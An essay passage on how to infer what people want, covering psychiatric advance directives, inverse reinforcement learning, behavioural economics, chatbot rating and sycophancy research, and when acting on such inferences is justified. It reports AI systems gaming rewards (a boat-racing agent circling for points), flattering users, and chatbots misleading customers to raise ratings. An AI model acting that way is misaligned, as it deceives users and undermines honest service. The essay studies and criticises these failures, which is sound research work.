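Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder knows that her manic episodes begin with sleeplessness and reckless spending. She might write that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for three nights and starts giving away money, her sister should call the psychiatrist. She might also allow the psychiatrist to keep her in hospital for up to three weeks and give her a drug that has helped before, but not the one that made her tremble. When the episode comes, she will say that she has never felt better. The psychiatrist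 can then point to her instructions instead of guessing what she will say afterwards.

A directive that a patient writes before treatment begins avoids several of the problems with later approval. That treatment can't have influenced what she wrote, although earlier treatment may have. She also specifies in it which signs should count as losing her judgement, so the doctor can't choose them after seeing that she disagrees. A relative or doctor may still have pressed her to sign, so someone independent should talk to her alone before she signs.

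Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. In a British survey published in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers about such directives from 565 people with bipolar disorder. The directives appealed to 82% of them, most of whom explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Another 12% rejected the directives, some because they thought their wishes during an episode were just as valid. The respondents had volunteered for the survey, and many were probably judging something they had never tried.

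Few people make advance plans of any kind without help. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues reported in 2006 that only 4% to 13% of psychiatric outpatients in five American cities had completed an advance directive, though at least two thirds said they would want one if they had help. These were ordinary directives, which mostly record the treatments a person prefers or refuses.

The best trials also concern plans that are not self-binding. In 2004, a British trial of 160 people tested joint crisis plans, which patients draw up with their doctors. It found that 13% of those with a plan experienced compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of those without one. Shah and Basu wrote in 2010 that these plans reduce compulsory admissions, but a larger British trial, with 569 people, found almost no difference in 2013 (18% compared with 20%). A French trial of 394 people, published in 2022,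 tested directives that patients wrote with the help of trained people who had been mentally ill themselves. Of the patients with directives, 27% had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the others. Planning can evidently reduce the use of force, at least when patients get suitable help. But these trials don't show whether people who ask doctors to overrule them are glad when it happens.

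### Which self should prevail

When the woman with bipolar disorder refuses the treatment she asked for, her doctor has two conflicting sets of instructions from her. One reason to follow the earlier set is that she wrote it calmly, with experience of past episodes, and will have to live with the debts when this one ends. But she is refusing now, and the staff would have to hold her down tonight to treat her. She may also have learned something since she signed, such as that the drug she once accepted has begun to damage her kidneys.

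Many would apply the directive only once she has lost the capacity to decide, and let her change her mind like anybody else until then. But doctors can often treat her without a directive at that point, so under this rule it adds little except her choice of treatment. Its supporters want it to apply earlier, when she can still explain the risks fluently but already shows the signs she listed. Critics reply that this lets doctors use a document she now rejects to override her, even though she would pass the ordinary test of capacity.

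Dementia makes the conflict harder when, as with Alzheimer's disease, the person will never recover and be able to say which decision was right. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's who seemed remarkably happy. He argued that if she had asked, while competent, not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness, doctors should respect that wish even though she now enjoyed her life. Rebecca Dresser objected that Margo's present interests should count for more than concerns she no longer has.

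The woman with bipolar disorder will probably recover, so we can check her directive by asking her about it later. Some months after the episode, an independent person can ask whether she wants to renew it, change it or tear it up, and make all three equally easy. If she renews it after staff have used force on her at her earlier request, we have good evidence that the directive reflects what she wants. If she tears it up, her doctors should not rely on it again.

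None of this helps with a first crisis. About 29% of the patients in the wider European project had never been in a psychiatric hospital before, so they had no earlier episode from which to learn what they would want. Their doctors could only ask relatives or rely on what former patients had said, and they could not reliably predict from either which patients would later approve.

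## Inferring what people want from behaviour and feedback

A psychiatrist has little evidence of what a new patient wants, but many companies have years of data on their customers' behaviour. A streaming service has records of which films a customer finished, and a chatbot's developers know which answers users liked. A computer could use such data to estimate what people want without asking anyone to reconsider a choice or try a new way of life. However, even a large set of records only shows what people did, so inferring what they want also requires an assumption about how well they choose.

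### One pattern of behaviour, many possible wants

Engineers often train programs by reinforcement learning. They write a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. It is hard to write a rule that captures what the engineers want. For example, a program for a boat-racing game got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead observes how a person behaves and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

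Most programs of this kind assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption. In their model, a person's "policy", written π, is what they would do in every possible situation. The policy depends on a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and bad habits, so p(R) = π. The observer can see the policy but has to work out both the planner and the reward function.

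Suppose a woman takes the cake whenever her cafeteria offers cake and fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks what she wants most | Cake |
| Fruit | Picks what she wants least | Cake |
| Neither | Takes cake out of habit | Cake |

The second explanation reverses both the planner and R from the first. If a planner turns R into π, a planner that does the opposite turns −R into π, because the two reversals cancel out.

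Watching her for longer doesn't help. She might also walk across town for cake and pay double for it, but so would a woman who wants fruit and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every possible reward function would still fit even if an observer knew a person's policy perfectly and could predict everything the person would ever do. Asking her may not settle the matter either, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. If she says she loves cake, we have to assume that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly before we can conclude that she wants it. The ballot at the warehouse relied on the same assumption.

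A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which the gap between its result and the best possible result is at least half as large as it could be.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this rule on explanations of behaviour, measuring each explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function.

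Empty explanations of the woman's behaviour, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does" or "she wants nothing and acts this way regardless", need programs at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for any explanation. That shortest program already describes a planner and a reward function. A few extra lines can run the planner on the reward function to produce her policy, and a few more can turn that policy into either empty explanation.

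The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of what these people wanted would have to include how far the number had distorted each price. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture, and it assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the explanation that reverses both the woman's wants and her planning is about as short as the true one, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she loves cake or hates it.

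We do know such things about one another. If a woman crosses town for cake, hardly anyone would think she hates it, because we assume that people don't reliably pursue what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a *normative assumption*. We use it to separate the choices that express a person's wants from the mistakes, which we can't do from the choices alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you. People know that he is probably angry and that this is not a good thing, but a programmer would have to tell a computer so. People share enough of these assumptions to agree about most everyday wants, but they agree much less about whether, for example, eating a third slice of cake is a mistake.

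Looking inside someone's brain would help only if we could interpret what we found. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want his money and believe, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. If her brain had a part labelled "estimate chances from cards", we could see whether she was using it. Without such labels, a neuroscientist needs further assumptions to say what each part is doing.

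### What a model of temptation adds

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) discusses a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program that treats bad choices as random slips will infer that this person wants to smoke, because random slips would not happen every day. It will also predict the next cigarette very well. So predicting behaviour well is not enough to show that a program has found out what somebody wants.

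Evans and colleagues assumed instead that people overvalue rewards that come soon. In their model, a reward that is *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures the person's impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, because they count for about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, the person will change their mind and take the $100.

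The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to a woman and a donut is worth 6. She starts five minutes from the donut shop, and the café is two minutes further on. At first the café counts for 10/8, or 1.25, and the donut for 6/6, or 1, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 6 and the café for 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in. If she knew herself better, she might take a longer route that avoided the shop.

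Evans and colleagues tested their model on a diner who chose lunch three times on a simple map. The diner ate at a donut shop twice and once took a detour around it to eat at a café. A model without temptation implied that the diner preferred donuts and went to the café by random error. Their model, which included temptation, gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, so adding temptation reversed the inferred preference.

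Of 50 people who saw the same lunches, 27 (54%) also thought the diner preferred the café, which could easily have happened if they had all guessed at random. Even unanimous agreement would have shown only that people share the assumption, because the diner was a figure on a map and didn't want anything. Other participants thought of explanations that didn't involve temptation. When a diner walked to the farther of two donut shops, some suggested that he didn't know about the nearer one or preferred the donuts at the other.

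With a suitable assumption, an observer can sometimes measure what people care about quite precisely. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If tests were always conclusive, all doctors would treat the same patients, and we could learn nothing about their priorities from their decisions. We can learn more when the diagnosis is uncertain. If a doctor treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack and nobody below that, she apparently considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

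Laidlaw and Russell proved that enough such decisions can identify this trade-off, even for some doctors who choose imperfectly, such as one who ignores part of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest. Their proof assumes that the doctor errs in a particular way, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's. If she instead treats at 20% because a 20% chance feels to her like 50%, she may think the two mistakes equally bad.

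Evans and colleagues made a more controversial assumption in the donut model. They treated the diner's preference from a distance as what she really wanted, and her preference at the shop door as a distortion. Someone could argue instead that people appreciate a donut properly only when it is in front of them.

### Economists and the inner rational agent

Economists have a similar dispute. They traditionally inferred what people want from their choices, but choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wouldn't sell it for less than $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The choices don't show which figure is the mistake, if either is.

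In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed following a person's choices where they are consistent and accepting ambiguity where they conflict. Roughly, one option counts as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If one student gave both of the typical answers about the mug, we could say that the mug was better for him than $3 and worse than $8, but not whether it was better than $5.

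To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel suggested criteria for setting some choices aside. The main one is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their behaviour doesn't show that they want to be run over. Similarly, suppose a man in a dark room chooses one thing when someone reads all the options aloud, and another when he has to read some of them himself. We should trust the first choice. On this view, a choice is a mistake if the person made it under such conditions and their other choices contradict it.

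Bernheim and Rangel were more doubtful about other criteria. Following the choice a person usually makes could mislead us, because she may choose best on the rare occasions when someone explains the options properly. Asking her which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter either, because her answer is another choice, made at a particular time, and we would need a reason to trust it more than the others. An economist who asks a dieter at breakfast whether her morning or evening choices should count has already favoured the morning ones. Asking her whether to trust that answer would only produce another choice with the same problem.

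Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences that people would have if they reasoned without error. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this "preference purification". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, wanted to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that economists study how the shell distorts choices but assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

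To test this assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They argue that the display might still influence SuperReasoner. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. If being rational required a settled preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would have no reason to think that Joe had held it all along.

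This is a good reason not to assume that everybody has a hidden preference about everything. Infante and colleagues still accept that people make some clear mistakes, such as paying more than they need to for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing. Their argument is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who don't assume that people have true preferences. Unless there was evidence that Joe had misunderstood his options, Bernheim and Rangel would leave the choice between cake and fruit undecided.

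*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing the way a person reasons from "structural rationality", which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. An economist could then look for preferences that would make Joe's attitudes coherent without supposing that an inner Joe already has them. But there may be several ways to make them coherent, as there were when Savage found that his lottery choices conflicted.

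Economists may be unable to recognise a mistake even when they agree on what counts as one. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to find choices that a perfect adviser with the same information could improve. One is to test whether people understood the options, another is to ask them how confident they are, and the third is to look for the same pattern of choices in a similar problem that has a right answer. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, many of the decisions were between a guaranteed sum and a chance of winning $30. The guaranteed sum exceeded the lottery's average payout in only half of these decisions, but people chose it 74% of the time.

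The three methods gave different answers about whether this caution was a mistake. People who had described the options correctly chose the certain sum slightly more often than people who hadn't (75% compared with 67%), so misunderstanding did not explain the caution. The similar problem replaced the lottery with a fixed payment that people had to calculate. People showed a similar bias there, which suggested that their caution about the lottery was also a mistake. But by the measure of confidence, the people who took the risk were the ones making mistakes.

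Bernheim and colleagues then found faults in the last two methods. People often reported low confidence because the lottery might turn out badly, even when they thought they had chosen well. The bias in the similar problem shrank sharply among people who understood that it involved no risk. The test of understanding worked better, but it missed a substantial share of the wrong choices in the problem with a right answer.

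### How ratings train a chatbot

Chatbot developers rely heavily on people's ratings. OpenAI described a widely used method in 2022, and other developers have since adapted it in many ways. A trained language model writes several answers to the same question, and people say which they prefer. The developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people preferred. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

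The reward model usually relies on this formula:

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises that to about 88%. The formula treats choices of B as random slips, the same assumption that led the simpler donut model to infer a preference for donuts. If many raters have a weakness for praise, the formula can't treat it as a weakness, so praise raises the score.

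A rating also records approval at the moment someone gives it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job and open a café. The chatbot gives him two answers, one praising his courage and the other pointing out that his savings would last four months. He rates them within a minute, before he has acted on either. If the café later closes, nobody asks him to change his rating. Raters hired by developers know even less, because they judge replies to strangers' questions and never hear what happened next.

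In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted in two published explanations that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the model had done well in routine tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. If OpenAI's account is right, those testers' unease was a better guide than the users' approval, though outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

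### Flattering answers and later regret

Experiments have since found that people often rate flattering answers highly. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants still rated these answers higher, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

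In three experiments on 3,285 people, published in 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that participants preferred chatbots that agreed with their political views to ones that challenged them. Talking to the agreeable chatbots made participants more extreme in their views and more certain of them.

Flattery doesn't always win trust, though. In an experiment with 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found that when a chatbot's manner was already very friendly, agreeing with users made it seem less genuine, so they trusted it less.

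People who prefer agreement aren't necessarily making a mistake. A woman who has just quarrelled with her sister may want sympathy tonight and advice next week. But Rathje's participants thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. If they believed they were getting an impartial opinion, they misunderstood what they were choosing, and Bernheim and Rangel would set a choice aside on that kind of evidence. A fairer test would be to tell people which chatbot was meant to agree with them and then ask which they wanted.

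Comparing ratings with what people think later would also help. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as when Claude writes a message to the user's partner and the user sends it unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with more potential for distortion.

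Ratings were lower than usual when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's words or its judgement of other people, and some of these users said they regretted it. But users who appeared to have acted on a false belief still gave high ratings. Checking for regret therefore misses mistakes that people haven't discovered. The study compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time, so we don't know how many users changed their minds.

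In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues compared chatbots trained on immediate and delayed ratings of their shopping advice to simulated customers. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings tended to mislead customers about the products, so satisfaction rose while customers got less of what they needed. Delaying the rating until the customer had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase reduced the problem, and human participants who used the resulting chatbots reached their goals more often and were more satisfied. Later judgements are harder to collect for advice about a marriage than for advice about a television, because the person may wait years to learn whether the advice was good and may never know how the alternative would have turned out.

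### Watching and clicking

Many companies use what people watch or click to infer what they want, without asking for a rating. According to Gorman and Armstrong, Netflix began with customers' ratings of DVDs but found viewing behaviour more useful for its business.

Gorman and Armstrong built a simulation to show how this can go wrong. Each day, a program chose one of 1,000 videos for a user. Each video had five features that appealed to the user's preferences and five that were tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watched to the end depended equally on both sets of features. The user finished about 77% of the videos chosen by a program that had full information about the user and maximised viewing, but only about 46% of those chosen by a program that always picked the video the user would most enjoy.

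Gorman and Armstrong also scored how much each video was worth to the user compared with doing something else. The first program averaged about −2.4 and the second about +3. A third program started out knowing only the user's preferences and did less harm than the first, but its choices got worse for the user as it learned which tricks worked. These results follow from how they set up the simulation, especially the assumption that the tricks were worth nothing to the user, so they show what could happen and not how often it does.

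In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 users of Twitter (now X) to judge tweets chosen by the site's algorithm and the newest tweets from accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). The algorithm favoured tweets that users were likely to click on or reply to. Users slightly preferred its selection overall, but not its political tweets. Of the algorithm's political tweets, 62% expressed anger and 46% hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of the political tweets in the chronological selection.

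Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it might also have shown users less from people they disagreed with. Neither measure is obviously right. A man may click on an angry tweet because he sensibly wants to know what his opponents think, then tell a researcher that he doesn't want such tweets because that answer sounds better.

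### Asking people about their values

Some researchers want to train AI systems on values that people have thought about. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer three divisive questions, including a request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in such a situation and summarised the interview in a "values card". A participant might start by insisting that a chatbot should tell a religious girl to obey her church, and end with a card about helping her talk to someone she trusts.

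Participants then read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If enough participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the resulting map a *moral graph* and proposed to train AI systems on the values ranked wisest. Like coherent extrapolated volition, the method is meant to find what people would care about if they were wiser, but it relies on living people's judgments about one change in values at a time.

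About 89% of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not won. As with other ratings, flattery could have raised these figures, because a person may enjoy seeing a chatbot turn their rough opinion into an eloquent principle. Participants also judged which value was wiser without seeing how advice based on those values had worked out.

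More encouragingly, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although the researchers had not told anyone to treat these women as experts. Participants may have recognised the benefit of experience, much as Mill hoped his competent judges would.

In 2025, Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others proposed a broader programme called full-stack alignment. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which would separate people's lasting values from passing preferences. Most of this work is still a proposal. To test it, researchers would have to check whether the values they call lasting do last, and whether those values predict people's later approval better than ordinary ratings do.

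### A test for claims based on data

A company that claims to have learned from people's data what they want could test the claim in four steps. Suppose it says that users who ask a chatbot about their plans really want frank criticism, even though they rate praise higher.

The company should first state its normative assumption. It might say that it will set aside ratings from users who mistook praise for an impartial opinion, and rely on choices by users who knew the purpose of each answer. It should also say what would prove this assumption wrong. If users still prefer an answer when they know it was only meant to encourage them, the company no longer has a reason to ignore the ratings.

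Next, it should predict answers that it hasn't seen. Using the records of half its users, it could make sealed predictions about which of the others would ask for a frank answer if someone explained the choice to them. The judge should compare these predictions with the usual baseline and with predictions based on the opposite assumption, that the ratings were right.

The third step is to invite users to reconsider. An interviewer would show them two of the chatbot's answers and their earlier ratings, explain the company's claim, and let them change the ratings, reject the claim, or do neither. Other users should hear the opposite claim, that they really want encouragement. The chatbot should not conduct these interviews. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system designed to satisfy people's wants can gain by changing those wants into ones that are easier to satisfy. They mention programs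 that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the product.

Finally, the company should ask again later. It could randomly give some users frank answers and others encouraging ones, wait three months, and ask everyone, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, which kind they would want next time. As in the warehouse trial, the company's claim would need majority support in each group.

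The later answers may contain mistakes too. A man whose café failed through bad luck may wish somebody had warned him, even if opening it was a reasonable risk. The company should therefore also report what people said when their plans succeeded. A critic could still reject the later answers and trust the first ratings, whatever the data showed. But he too would be making a normative assumption, and he should have to say what it predicts.

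## Deciding how far a tested claim may guide action

A company whose claim passed all four tests would know something about its users that some of them might not know about themselves. It could publish the result, change the chatbot's usual manner, or stop offering encouraging answers altogether. But even if the claim is right, that doesn't establish which of these actions, if any, the company may take.

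### Why being right doesn't put anyone in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the American philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone should rule because they know what should be done. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

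In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If Catholic doctrine were true, this principle would entitle Catholics to rule everybody else. Estlund finds that implausible, and thinks the argument is no better for economists. In his view, expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He doesn't require agreement from vicious people, such as those who think their race should rule the others.

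Estlund still wants good decisions. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but hardly anyone would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds a jailer even if the jailer rightly thinks the prisoner innocent. The verdict binds him partly because proper trials are fairly good at finding out who is guilty. Likewise, a warehouse manager with strong evidence that his workers would prefer teams may argue for teams and put them on the ballot, but he may not skip the vote.

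In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point, since somebody must decide which views count as reasonable, and many claimants would want to make that decision themselves. But the problem is smaller when the claim is about what people want for themselves, because we can ask them whether they accept it.

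Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan, who denies that he commits the fallacy when he argues against letting uninformed and irrational people vote. He objects that incompetent voters impose their mistakes on others, not that experts deserve power because they are experts. His objection might be a reason to limit someone's power over other people, but it doesn't justify overruling him about how he spends his own evenings.

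A stronger reply to Estlund is that refusing to act on good evidence also harms people. If the government in Andhra Pradesh had waited for complaints from the malnourished women Nussbaum describes, the women might have gone on drinking dirty water. Leaving things alone is also sometimes impossible. An employer has to start new workers on some pension default, even if it is no pension, and most may stay on it. Estlund's argument shows that knowledge isn't enough to justify ruling people, but it doesn't justify ignoring that knowledge. It also doesn't count against measures that involve no ruling, such as telling people what the tests found.

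### How likely the claim has to be

Suppose that acting on a claim brings a benefit *B* if the claim is true and does a harm *H* if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, the expected benefit is *pB* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Acting does more good than harm on average when

pB > (1 − p)H

which we can rearrange as

p > H/(B + H).

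If the harm of acting on a claim when it is false equals the benefit of acting on it when it is true, the claim has to be more likely than not to justify acting. If the harm is nine times as large, the claim has to be at least 90% likely.

Suppose many workers at the warehouse do paid overtime in the evenings, and the claimant says they would really rather be at home. The employer could remind workers of their hours so far before they sign up for more. It could change the default so that workers do overtime only if they ask to be put on a list. Or it could ban evening overtime. The table gives invented figures, in points per worker per year.

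| Measure | Benefit if the claim is true | Harm if it is false | Act only if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Default | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Ban | 8 | 12 | 60% |

A measure can be better than doing nothing and still be the wrong choice, because a milder one may do better. Compared with the default, the ban adds 2 points of benefit if the claim is true and 9 points of harm if it is false. So the ban beats the default only if the probability that the claim is true is above 9/11, or about 82%. At 70%, the ban would be better than doing nothing but worse than the default.

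The result also depends on who supplies the figures. A claimant who is sure that nobody wants to work in the evening will think a ban does almost no harm. The employer should ask the workers who do overtime, since a man who sends the money to his mother can say how much losing it would hurt them both. The probability should come from the tests. Some workers who wanted to go home may also resent being sent home, which would lower the benefit of a ban. If their resentment cancels the benefit, no probability is high enough to justify a ban.

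### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The 60% threshold applies only if a mistaken ban lasts as long as a good one. Over ten years, a ban that the workers want is worth 80 points to each of them. If they don't want it and the employer lifts it after a year, each worker loses only 12 points, and the threshold falls to 12/(12 + 80), or 13%. If the employer takes five years to lift it, the threshold is 43%. If the employer can never lift it, perhaps because it has sold the machines that the evening shift used, each worker loses 120 points over the ten years and the threshold is back at 60%.

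But even 60% is too low for a permanent ban if the employer could test the claim first. Suppose a year's trial at another site would settle whether the claim is true. If it is true, each worker loses 8 points by waiting. If it is false, each worker avoids losing 120. Acting at once is therefore better only if the probability that the claim is true is above 120/128, or about 94%. An employer who is 80% sure should still wait.

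Any reformer can promise that a measure is temporary in order to qualify for the low threshold for reversible measures. In the example, the 13% threshold should apply only if someone will check the results after a year and the workers can force the employer to lift the ban. An expiry date is better than a promise because the ban ends unless the employer makes a case for renewing it.

### The people the average hides

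A figure of 75% can mean two things here. We may think there is a 75% chance that the claim is true of all the workers and a 25% chance that it is true of none. Or we may know that it is true of three workers in four. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but more testing can help only in the first, because in the second we already know that a quarter of the workers don't want the ban.

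Suppose that 300 of the 400 workers would rather be at home and 100 want the overtime. A ban makes the 300 better off by 8 points each and leaves the other 100 worse off by 12 points each. The employer could truthfully report that three quarters of its workers endorsed the ban and that the average worker was 3 points better off. But no worker is 3 points better off, and 100 have lost income they wanted.

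Under the default, the 300 gain only 6 points each, or 1,800 in total, because some of them will still sign up on impulse and regret it. If a quarter of the other workers never get round to joining the list, those 25 lose 12 points each, or 300 in total. The net gain is 1,500, so the default beats the ban even though it helps the majority less.

This depends on how easy it is to opt out. If half of the hundred never joined the list, the total gain would be 1,200, the same as under the ban. So the employer should find out whether the people who stayed off the list knew about it, and whether they were afraid to ask.

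Some measures don't allow an opt-out. A town that adds fluoride to its water can't easily leave out a quarter of the houses, though it might offer those households filters. When even an alternative like this is impossible, the people who object have a stronger claim to take part in the decision.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

The best-known example of justified interference comes from Mill's *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of falling, the man may have a good reason to take it, so the official should warn him and let him decide. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are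 delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The official assumes only that the man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, and he can check this by telling him. That makes his reasoning different from the real-self argument that Berlin feared, though it may sound similar. He doesn't need to be very sure of his assumption before he grabs the man's arm. If a minute's delay does 1 point of harm and saving the man's life brings 10,000 points of benefit, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving him more than justifies the delay, though it doesn't justify holding him all afternoon.

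In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended *soft paternalism*, the view that the state may stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is substantially involuntary, or while it finds out whether it is. Ignorance, threats, drugs or illness could all make a choice involuntary. Feinberg set a higher standard of voluntariness for choices that risked graver or less reversible harm. This is reasonable, but an official who disapproves of a choice could keep raising the standard until nobody met it. He should therefore set the standard before he knows what people will choose, just as a claimant should fix the idealising conditions in advance.

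Telling people something is justified if it is true and relevant, but setting a default for them needs more justification. Thaler and Sunstein called gentle measures such as defaults "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. In *Nudge* (2008), they said the aim was to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Defaults can have large effects. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. Of these employees, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up. But many of the new employees stayed at the low default savings rate, including some who would probably have saved more if they had chosen a rate themselves.

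If employees tend to stay wherever their employer puts them, staying in a savings plan is weak evidence that they want to save. In a better test, the employer would enrol a random half of new employees, leave the rest out, explain both options to everyone and make switching easy. If many more people switched into the plan than out of it, the employer would have better evidence that employees wanted to save.

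Planners try to work out what people would prefer if they chose flawlessly. Sugden objects that nobody can interview such a chooser, so in practice the planner does the judging. Sunstein replied in 2018 that many nudges help people get what they already want, as a navigation system helps a driver reach a destination she has entered, and that many people know they lack self-control and would welcome some help. Sugden disagreed mainly about self-control, because he thought planners too readily assumed that people who eat badly wish someone would stop them. An employer can find out whether workers would want such help by asking them before making the change.

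A ban needs much stronger evidence. The claimant should have compared the ban with a default and asked people who had heard the other side and, where possible, had lived under both arrangements. Even with this evidence, the claimant should have to win a vote or a negotiation, because a ban also binds people who disagree.

Using force on one person requires evidence about that person. Instructions that a psychiatric patient wrote while she was well should count for more than the approval rate among other patients.

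In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance, and aims to remove an urgent evil instead of building an ideal society. If the reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and officials can correct it. A government that rebuilds a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change had which effect. It will also provoke so many complaints that the planners will have to ignore them, including the reasonable ones, even though complaints are the best evidence that a claim about what people want is wrong.

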